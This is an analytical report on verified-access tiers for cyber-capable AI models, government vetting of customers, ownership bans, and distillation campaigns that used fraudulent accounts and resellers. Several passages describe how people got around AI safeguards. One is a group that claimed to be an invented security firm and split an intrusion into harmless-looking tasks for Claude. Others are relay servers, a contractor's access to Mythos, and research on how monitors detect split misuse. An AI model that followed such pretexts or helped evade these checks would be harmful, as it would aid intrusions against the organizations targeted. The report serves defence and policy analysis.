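In *Structured Access* (2022), AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane argued that developers should let people use powerful models through an interface the developer controls, instead of publishing the model files. The developer could then limit what users do and stop them from altering the model to escape those limits. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a version of the know-your-customer check used in banking. Cloud companies would identify anyone renting enough computing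 power to train a frontier model, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Today's access tiers combine the two ideas, but they check the people who use a finished model rather than those who train one.

### OpenAI's tiers

In April 2025 OpenAI announced an ID check for organizations that build software on its models. Each government ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. This limit makes a nominee less useful than in a company register, where one person can serve many companies at once.

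OpenAI's automated filters were getting in the way of legitimate security work, so the company launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a way around the filters for people who prove their identity, and an invitation-only programme for teams that need more access.

In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that no company should decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, and hoped to automate them over time. It also warned that it might limit access where it could not see how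 the model was being used, such as when it does not retain a customer's data or when the customer reaches the model through another company's platform.

Two days later OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up, including Bank of America and Cisco. American and British government evaluators also got access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and safeguards.

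Since August the programme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks on systems. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI gave its models advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, and counted how often they complied. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only under Red, completed 95.0 percent. Blue helps with plenty of other work, but an attacker would have needed Red access to get help with almost all of these requests.

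In August, OpenAI described Red as open to approved individuals as well as organizations. It now accepts only organizations, though some individuals have access as an exception. Its strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards under Blue. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialized model, requires a further approval on top of Red, and API requests must come from network addresses on an approved list.

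Individuals show a government ID and go through know-your-customer checks, and OpenAI also looks at signals such as the state of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For organizations, which follow a separate process, OpenAI's general business check requires a legal name, an address and, on request, a tax or registration number, according to its *API Organization Verification*. OpenAI may compare these with official records and carry out "compliance or risk screening". Daybreak reviewers may then ask about the organization's security skills and its planned work. They also consider whether the applicant can strengthen computer security more broadly, which probably favours firms with a reputation.

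OpenAI does not say whether its risk screening includes a search for the beneficial owner, and its support staff will not explain the checks behind a refusal. Withholding this explanation is reasonable because it would help front organizations get past the checks, but it leaves honest firms guessing why they were refused.

### The hardware-key rule

From 1 June, individuals using OpenAI's most permissive models had to turn on stronger account security. On 1 September OpenAI began requiring every individual member to log in with a passkey stored on a physical security key, though it gave existing members until 1 October. OpenAI said in May that organizations could instead attest that their login system resists phishing.

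The key makes it much harder to steal an approved account or pass its login to somebody far away. But it doesn't show what its owner intends, and an employee of a front organization can register one like anyone else, so the rule mainly protects honest members from account theft.

OpenAI's contract may also do little to deter a front organization. A customer must cover other people's losses if someone misuses its access, and the usual limits on liability do not apply. A bank would take that seriously, but a shell company with no assets has little to lose. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the extra questions for applicants "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work together with other safeguards.

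After correcting a technical issue in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. In its notice, OpenAI apologized for the error but did not give the cause or the number of accounts affected.

### Anthropic's partners and its verification programme

In April 2026, Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. It began by offering the model to organizations it chose itself, through Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number at about 40. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* put the first group at about 50 and reported that Anthropic was adding 150 more, from over 15 countries. Many ran software or infrastructure that many people depend on, in fields such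 as energy, water and healthcare. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly joined too.

Anthropic picked the members by hand, and they include organizations as well known as NATO, so a paper company would have little chance of getting in. The weak point is that an employee or contractor of a genuine member could pass the access on, and 200 organizations have a great many employees. The reports describe the members' work but mention no formal checks, so it is unclear what Anthropic asked them before letting them in.

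Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes applications. The program began with a single level. An early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organizations whose data Anthropic did not retain. On 6 October the program introduced three tiers, all of which include the newer Mythos models.

Defense Access is for ordinary security work and is open to individuals with a photo ID. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number, and every applicant describes the work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

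Red Team Access is for people who attack computer systems with the owner's permission, and Anthropic asks them for much more. An established testing firm can show a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
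- at least two testers with recognized certificates
- a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is a better test of need than the one in Texas, which GAO's fake company passed with only promises, because a company with no real business would struggle to produce past work and qualified testers.

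Some requirements still depend on applicants' promises. Red Team applicants must attest that they carry out background checks and use devices the organization controls. Anthropic can enforce certain rules through account settings, which keep access off until the customer complies, but it can't verify background checks this way.

Specialized Access covers testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test such systems and say what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no target for how long the review takes. Up to 25 people per organization can use this tier, compared with 75 for Red Team Access.

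OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies have moved closer together. In April OpenAI wanted to check thousands of people automatically, while Anthropic was picking a few dozen organizations. By the autumn Anthropic was accepting individuals at its lowest tier, and OpenAI was reserving its highest tier for organizations. Both now use light checks for a large group and a slower review for a small one.

These programmes concern computer security. Anthropic's programme leaves its biology safeguards unchanged at every tier. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a separate programme through which vetted life-science customers could get a less restricted version of the model.

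### Which checks the tiers make

| Tier | Entity or person exists | Ownership | Need | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individuals | Government ID | Does not apply | Intended use | Monitoring |
| Daybreak Blue and Red, organizations | Official records | Not public | Security skills and planned work | Monitoring, ban on resale |
| GPT-6 Cyber | As for Red | Not public | Separate approval, criteria not public | Monitoring, approved network addresses |
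| Project Glasswing | Anthropic chose known organizations | Not public | Role in important software or infrastructure | Not public |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Photo ID or business registration | Not among the listed questions | Description of the work | Monitoring of retained data, with exemptions |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Business registration | Not among the listed questions | Independent evidence of skills or past work | As for Defense Access |
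| Anthropic Specialized Access | Business registration | Review with the US government, details not public | Authority to test critical systems | As for Defense Access |

The ownership column is the weakest. Banks must ask about a company's owners, but neither AI company publishes a similar question for its security tiers. Anthropic does have an ownership rule that covers all its customers, and it could be buying ownership data or asking about owners later in the review. If it relies on applicants to notice the rule and withdraw, the rule will exclude only honest applicants.

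### Washington begins approving customers

In June 2026, US President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

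The government soon went further, this time by directive. That month Anthropic introduced Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a limited group. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Within days the government barred foreign nationals from using either one, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. It probably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, because verifying a company does not establish its employees' citizenship.

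On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. It did not name the roughly 20 customers and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Hours later Anthropic said the government had cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), but Fable 5 stayed offline.

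Releasing the more dangerous version first makes some sense if officials were concerned about who would use the model, because they can vet a short list of customers but not the public. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, doubted the concern itself, saying almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the action that had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Representative Lori Trahan objected to appointees choosing companies one by one with "No law. No process. No oversight."

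In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was now dictating which companies got the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak both needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle, while the White House described participation as voluntary.

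Both accounts could be accurate. If developers submit their lists voluntarily and officials object to some names, the White House can say it approves nothing. A developer that had just seen Anthropic withdraw two models would still be unlikely to ignore an objection.

Much less is known about how officials choose. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies models before their public release, and reports confusion about it outside the administration. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials consider ownership, security, usefulness or political connections. Officials may have information that no AI company could get, such as an intelligence report about a customer's owner. But British officials had good intelligence about Matrix Churchill and still approved its licences.

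Some of these restrictions have since eased. OpenAI now lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models customers can use with standard safeguards and no Daybreak approval. Under Anthropic's published rules, the government takes part in reviews only for Specialized Access. That is a much narrower role than CNBC described in July, though it is not public whether officials still see the other customer lists.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

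The June directive concerned the nationality of users, but Anthropic had already addressed the nationality of owners. Its terms barred customers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) that companies from such places were still getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

Anthropic therefore extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world whose ownership puts them under the control of a barred region, including any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms with headquarters there. RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called the move an industry first. The threshold is slightly looser than the US Treasury's for sanctioned owners, which starts at exactly 50 percent. A company owned equally by a Chinese firm and a Singaporean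 one falls just below Anthropic's threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse it if it judged that the Chinese side was in control.

Anthropic imposed the ban mainly because authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or help intelligence services, wherever those companies operate. It also feared these companies would use its models to build tools for rival militaries, or to speed up their own AI development through distillation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

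### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as linked to China's military, and Alibaba is challenging its listing in court. The sales were legal because American export controls did not generally stop Chinese-owned companies from using AI software, and Singapore is not a restricted location.

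OpenAI told the newspaper that it blocks direct access from mainland China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its models in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access", it said, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). Google said it offered its services in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation. It also conceded that geographic limits are easy to get around. That is a fair objection to relying on location alone, but it does not explain why ownership should be ignored.

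OpenAI's policy depends on monitoring, and the same report includes a case that tests it. After the Financial Times got in touch, OpenAI said it had suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba the month before, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026) adds that OpenAI suspected distillation and had told the American authorities. If the suspicion was right, the monitoring worked, but only after the users had collected some outputs, which a suspension can't recover.

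A subsidiary that openly belongs to Alibaba is not a front. OpenAI's policy lets such a company apply under its own name, so OpenAI knows whose account it is watching. Anthropic refuses such companies, which gives anyone in the group who still wants access a reason to hide the owner. Export controls gave Iraq's buyers the same reason. This is a real drawback of Anthropic's rule, but not a decisive one. Knowing the customer's name is little protection if the danger is that a government can compel the customer to help it, and a company that hides its owner at least has to spend money and effort to do so.

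OpenAI has since become somewhat more cautious. It has been tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, according to *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the passkey standard. Anthropic admitted in July that its ban was hard to enforce. The week before the Financial Times report, it had begun closing the routes that barred users were taking around the ban.

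## How barred users reached frontier models and what exposed them, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic described how people got around its ban months before it admitted that the ban was hard to enforce. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Because of the ban, the accounts had to hide who was using them.

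### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic, with over 13 million exchanges. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, had a little over 150,000. The three companies mostly wanted skills that are expensive to develop, such as coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude write harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from those topics.

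Many of the requests looked innocent on their own. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. But variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests, as if one system were dividing the work among them.

These signals linked the accounts to one another but did not show who ran them. To identify the operators, Anthropic used network addresses, server details and request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms.

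Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A large group of supposedly unrelated accounts that all switch overnight is suspicious, even though honest customers switch to new models too.

Anthropic published no logs, so outsiders can't check its attribution, and it competes with the companies it accused. Its American rivals reported similar activity that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign against its Gemini models but named no culprit, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

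The three campaigns may also have been unusually easy to trace, because the companies left metadata that pointed to their own staff. If a campaign had been more careful, Anthropic might have closed many of its accounts without learning who owned them, or missed it altogether.

### Twenty-six exchanges a day

In a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen AI team of operating fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities (Kundu, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). According to the letter, the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

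Spread evenly, that is not much use per account:

28.8 million exchanges ÷ 25,000 accounts ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A programmer who works with Claude all day could easily send more. Some of the accounts were presumably much busier than others, but a rule that flags only heavy individual users could still miss most of a campaign like this. To find the campaign, a provider has to link the accounts, as investigators at Danske's Estonian branch did by searching for shared addresses.

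In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for the types of account most often abused. The Alibaba campaign began two months later and used slightly more accounts than the earlier three campaigns combined. Anthropic wrote its letter seven weeks after the campaign started, so it noticed much faster than British Customs did with Matrix Churchill. But copied answers are useful immediately, whereas machine tools take months to build and ship.

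OpenAI suspended Alibaba-affiliated users the same month. If both companies' suspicions are right, users linked to Alibaba did much the same thing on both services, as permitted customers at OpenAI and through false accounts at Anthropic. OpenAI's policy made it easier to know whom to suspend but did not prevent the conduct.

### What three American agencies added

In an April memo, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

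On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A). It names six companies: the three from February plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse them of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

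The agencies' indicators are the most useful part for anyone trying to spot a hidden user. Some of them appear in summaries by SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They include:

- a new account that uses its full allowance immediately instead of building up to it
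- usage out of proportion to the subscription, or on the scale of a large company
- several accounts with similar registration and payment details
- one account in use from many network addresses
- frequent switching between models
- thousands to millions of queries on a single topic

The second sign is high usage relative to a subscription's price. To save money, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, according to the agencies. A subscription priced for one person therefore showed the usage of several.

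A provider can check all of these signs without relying on what the customer says. But an honest start-up that has just left a competitor may also use its full allowance on the first day, and a researcher who compares models switches between them constantly. SecureWorld warns that rules based on behaviour can mistake a large business customer for a distillation campaign, and vice versa. As with bank alerts, two signs are much stronger evidence when they come from different sources. Matching payment details and a narrow range of topics make a good pair, but heavy use on the first day and heavy use relative to the price paid may reflect the same activity.

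Parts of the advisory don't make sense. The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it copied includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so Moonshot didn't need a false account to use it. These mistakes barely weaken the general charge, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists of models.

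The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development. But this evidence shows only that the companies thought the answers were worth a lot of effort, not how much the answers improved their models. CNAS supports strong action against distillation but concedes that measuring this properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data.

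Anthropic's published count of exchanges is not enough on its own to show that Claude's answers were central to DeepSeek's R1 model. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. If DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length, its share was about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens. That is less than the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used in one stage of training R1. DeepSeek may have collected far more from other developers, or from Claude through accounts that Anthropic never found.

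Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang rejected the allegations as a deliberate attack on the country's AI progress. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's request for comment. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than directing them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence that the government was aware.

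Distillation is a standard technique, and American AI companies face lawsuits from authors and artists who say the companies trained on their work illegally, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out. Both points are a fair reply to accusations of theft, but they don't excuse using false accounts. The law is less clear than those accusations suggest. When Anthropic asked the government for help in June, export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation, according to Osmonbekov (2026). CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials to gain access may be wire fraud.

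### Why a reseller hides its customers

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants make their living selling access to American AI models. They take payment in yuan and forward their customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. Chinese developers call such services transfer stations.

A reseller holds the account while someone else uses it, so a provider can check the account holder thoroughly and still learn nothing about a customer in Beijing. Resellers may put several customers on one account or spread one customer's requests across many. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic closed an account, the operators replaced it.

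ChinaTalk argues that the resellers serve a much larger market of ordinary Chinese developers, and that descriptions such as Anthropic's wrongly present them as something a few AI companies designed for copying models. Some of these developers pay as little as 10 percent of the official price. They are breaking Anthropic's rules too, but most are probably just writing software, and their requests make the distillers' requests harder to find.

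Tom's Hardware reports that resellers can charge so little because some use stolen credentials, some secretly substitute a different model for the one the customer paid for, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. An AI company could buy that data and use it to distil Claude without sending Claude a request. The answers would come from thousands of programmers who had used Claude for their own purposes, so there would be no repetitive prompts for Anthropic to notice.

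When credentials are stolen, the account belongs to a genuine customer who has passed every check. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes thefts that left victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. An unexpected bill may be the first sign of theft, and the victim sees it before the provider has any reason to suspect a problem. Shutting down the sellers is slow. According to CNAS, in December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, naming defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

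### Counting relay servers

Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, has produced the best public count of this market. It confirmed 10,867 relay servers from eight days of scanning data and later raised the total to more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026). The first batch was spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of it, so any one host could remove only a small part. Nearly all of that batch ran one of two publicly available programs, so the scan may have missed relays that work differently. The total also doesn't measure how many people use the relays or how many accounts are behind them.

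In one group of 304 relays, Team Cymru saw connections from more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong. Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic and uploaded 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but it could not confirm distillation because it could not see the prompts or answers.

The 58-to-1 ratio is weak evidence of distillation, because ordinary programmers could produce a similar one. A coding assistant may resend long files and the earlier conversation with each request and get back a few changed lines. Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies. The addresses are more useful than the ratio, because a provider can look up which accounts used them and read their prompts.

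### Who can see what

CNAS sorts the evidence of distillation into four types. A reseller spoils three of them.

| Signal | What it covers | What the model's seller sees behind a reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the user asks and what the model answers | The real requests and answers |
| Identity | Account details, payment method, age of the account | An account that the reseller supplied |
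| Network | Where the request comes from | The relay's address |
| Behaviour | Volume, timing and patterns across accounts | A mixture of many customers |

The reseller has to pass on the prompt for the model to answer it, which helps explain why repetitive prompts were so important in the February cases. But a prompt is hard to judge without the other three signals, since the request for an expert data analyst looks suspicious only when hundreds of linked accounts send it.

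A developer that sells its model directly can see all four signals. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon instead of Anthropic, so Amazon can see all four and Anthropic may see few or none. Amazon promises that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers." Honest companies have good reason to want that promise, because their prompts may contain business secrets or patients' records.

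The promise keeps the evidence from the developer, which has the strongest reason to look at it because copying hurts it most. A cloud company's business does not depend on any one model staying ahead, and the big cloud companies even offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Cloud companies can still look for distillation themselves, but CNAS thinks complicated contracts can leave it unclear whether the developer or the cloud company is responsible for stopping it.

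Some services route a customer's requests among many developers' models. They have plenty of legitimate users, who want the cheapest model for each task or a backup when one fails. But the model's seller may see only the routing service's name and address, so a campaign split among several sellers benefits from the aggregation gap. The gap is wider here than it was for the opioid wholesalers, because each pharmacy ordered under its own name and the DEA could in principle add up its orders.

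### Mythos and the contractor

Bloomberg reported that a handful of users in a private chat group got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's practices to guess where the model was. They used it continuously, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

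Reporters made the case public. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems. That wording suggests Anthropic learned of the access from outside, though it may already have noticed something.

This case was diversion, because the group used a contractor's genuine access to a vendor's systems to reach a model it had no permission to use. Nobody set up a front or lied on an application. Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing carefully, but the group came in through a supplier, which that selection did not check. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought a leak was almost inevitable anyway, since thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. Most of the September indicators would not have helped, because a few curious people generate little traffic.

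### A false employer and a front research centre

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

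The firm existed only in what the group told the model. Anthropic had not approved the group as security testers, and nobody had asked for a company registration or a client's permission. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for about ten days, closing accounts as it found them. It says the attack eventually triggered detection because it was sustained. Usage monitoring therefore exposed the group, but only after it had broken into some organizations.

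This case is a good argument for the verified tiers that came later. If a model gives its strongest hacking help only to customers who can document their past work and show that they have qualified testers, a user can no longer get that help just by claiming to work for an invented employer. The same group might then try to set up or buy a security firm, which would take more time and money and leave records that investigators could trace.

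The third case involved a front research centre with a real office in Latin America. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign whose operators ran the centre, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them.

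OpenAI exposed this centre after linking the campaign to ChatGPT accounts. As described, the centre was cover for the influence work, not a way to get OpenAI's approval. But of the three, it most resembles the fronts in earlier cases, and an organization like it would be hard to vet as an applicant. It would have an address, employees and published work, and the employees could sincerely explain what they thought the research was for. According to police, staff at SCOPE, the Malaysian centrifuge-parts factory, were similarly misled about the purpose of their work.

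### No known front in a trusted tier

As of December 2026, there is no public case of a front company getting into a verified-access tier for a frontier model. The closest parallel is in Anthropic's February account, which lists educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organizations as the routes people most often abused to set up fraudulent accounts. These routes, like verified access, depend partly on what applicants say about themselves. But Anthropic did not say that any of these accounts got past its limits on security work.

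The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring. The tiers are new, and Matrix Churchill supplied Iraq for nearly three years, so a front that joined one of these programmes this year could easily still have access. A provider that did find one might also close the account quietly, since an announcement would embarrass it and warn other fronts.

Most of the known cases involve ordinary accounts and very high volumes, which are also what the published indicators detect best. A front that wanted help with a single break-in could use one approved account for a few days, rather than 25,000 accounts or a million similar prompts, and much of its work would look like an honest tester's. To tell the difference, the provider would have to know whether the owner of the target system had agreed to the test.

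## Which lessons carry over to AI model access

Banks have a similar problem, because a payment rarely shows what it is for. How much of the older experience applies to AI depends on five differences between a model and the goods that earlier gatekeepers sold.

### How a model differs from a lathe or a drum of chemicals

An AI provider receives every request a customer makes and can keep a copy, while an exporter loses sight of a lathe once it crosses the border. This makes fronts much easier for the provider to catch. Among the older gatekeepers, only banks could monitor their customers in a similar way. The provider gives up its best evidence if it promises not to retain a verified customer's requests, or if the customer reaches the model through a cloud company whose contract keeps those requests private.

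A provider can also withdraw access immediately, whereas UN inspectors were still looking for Matrix Churchill's machines two years after Iraq invaded Kuwait. This makes it easier to stop a front once it has been noticed, but doesn't help the provider notice it. The front also keeps the answers it already has, and a list of weaknesses in a power company's network is still useful after a ban.

A patient front organization may need to use a model very little, which makes it harder to catch. Libya's centrifuge plant needed about a million parts, but someone planning a single break-in may need only a few days of help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases, a distillation campaign, involved the Fable or Mythos-class models. That is encouraging, but the report includes only a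 selection of the cases Anthropic noticed, and distillation is easy to notice because it takes so many requests.

Fronts are harder to catch in security and biology because honest work in those fields can look like misuse. A convenience store has no good reason to buy crates of decongestants, but attacking computer systems is a security tester's job. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could be the first step of a repair or of an attack. A monitor designed for the general public might flag half the customers in an access tier for security work, so the provider has to compare testers with other testers.

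Several companies sell similar models, which makes fronts harder to catch. A front that fails one seller's check can try the next, as customers did with formation firms, or split its work so that no seller sees all of it. A check on one company's customers also protects the public only while that company's model is ahead of the freely available ones. In February, OpenAI expected that many providers would soon offer strong hacking abilities, some in models anyone can download.

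### A tier small enough to check by hand

The bank detector described earlier caught 90 percent of fronts and wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest customers. Suppose an AI provider uses an equally good one on a tier of 1,000 organizations, five of which are fronts:

true alerts = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alerts = 995 × 0.02 ≈ 20

share of alerts that are right = 4.5 ÷ 24.4 ≈ 18 percent

Four in five alerts are still wrong, but there are only about 24 alerts in total. Staff can read the requests behind each one, ask the customer whose system it was testing, and call that system's owner. At two working days per review, one person could get through them all in about ten weeks.

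The number of alerts staff have to review depends mainly on how many honest customers are in these tiers. Nobody knows how many fronts there are, but with one instead of five, staff would still have about 21 alerts to review.

If the tier grows to 50,000 organizations and the share of fronts stays the same, the detector raises about 225 true alerts and 995 false ones. Reviewing them all would take 11 people one year. If all the new customers are honest and there are still only five fronts, fewer than one alert in 200 is true. Reviewers who see that many false alarms tend to stop looking carefully, or the company closes accounts without reviewing them, as banks have done in de-risking.

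These figures are for one round of screening. If the provider screens every month and the errors are independent, it will flag about 21 percent of its honest customers at least once in a year. The real share would be lower, because the same unusual customers would repeatedly be flagged by mistake.

### What monitors have detected so far

Nobody has published how often a monitor recognizes a front organization that has verified access. The closest research is on harmful projects split into many innocent-looking requests, sent from one account or several.

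*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) has the most relevant test for a front with a single approved account. It tested a monitor that judged users instead of single requests. The monitor picked up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each simulated user's history of 10 to 400, and a language model read them together. The score was the probability that the monitor would rate a harmful case as more suspicious than a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for whole histories with the larger of two language models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for the task. False alarms increased when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history, as they would for a front with a real cover business.

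In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers later looked for links between accounts. Their system grouped similar requests from all users as they arrived. When a group had enough mildly suspicious requests, a language model read them together and decided whether they belonged to one attack. About 99 percent of requests passed with almost no extra delay.

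*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used no account information. Its first program was trained to recognize when requests with little in common on the surface could serve the same harmful aim. A second program checked whether a request nearly repeated an earlier one. If it did, the earlier decision stood, which reduced false alarms about common questions.

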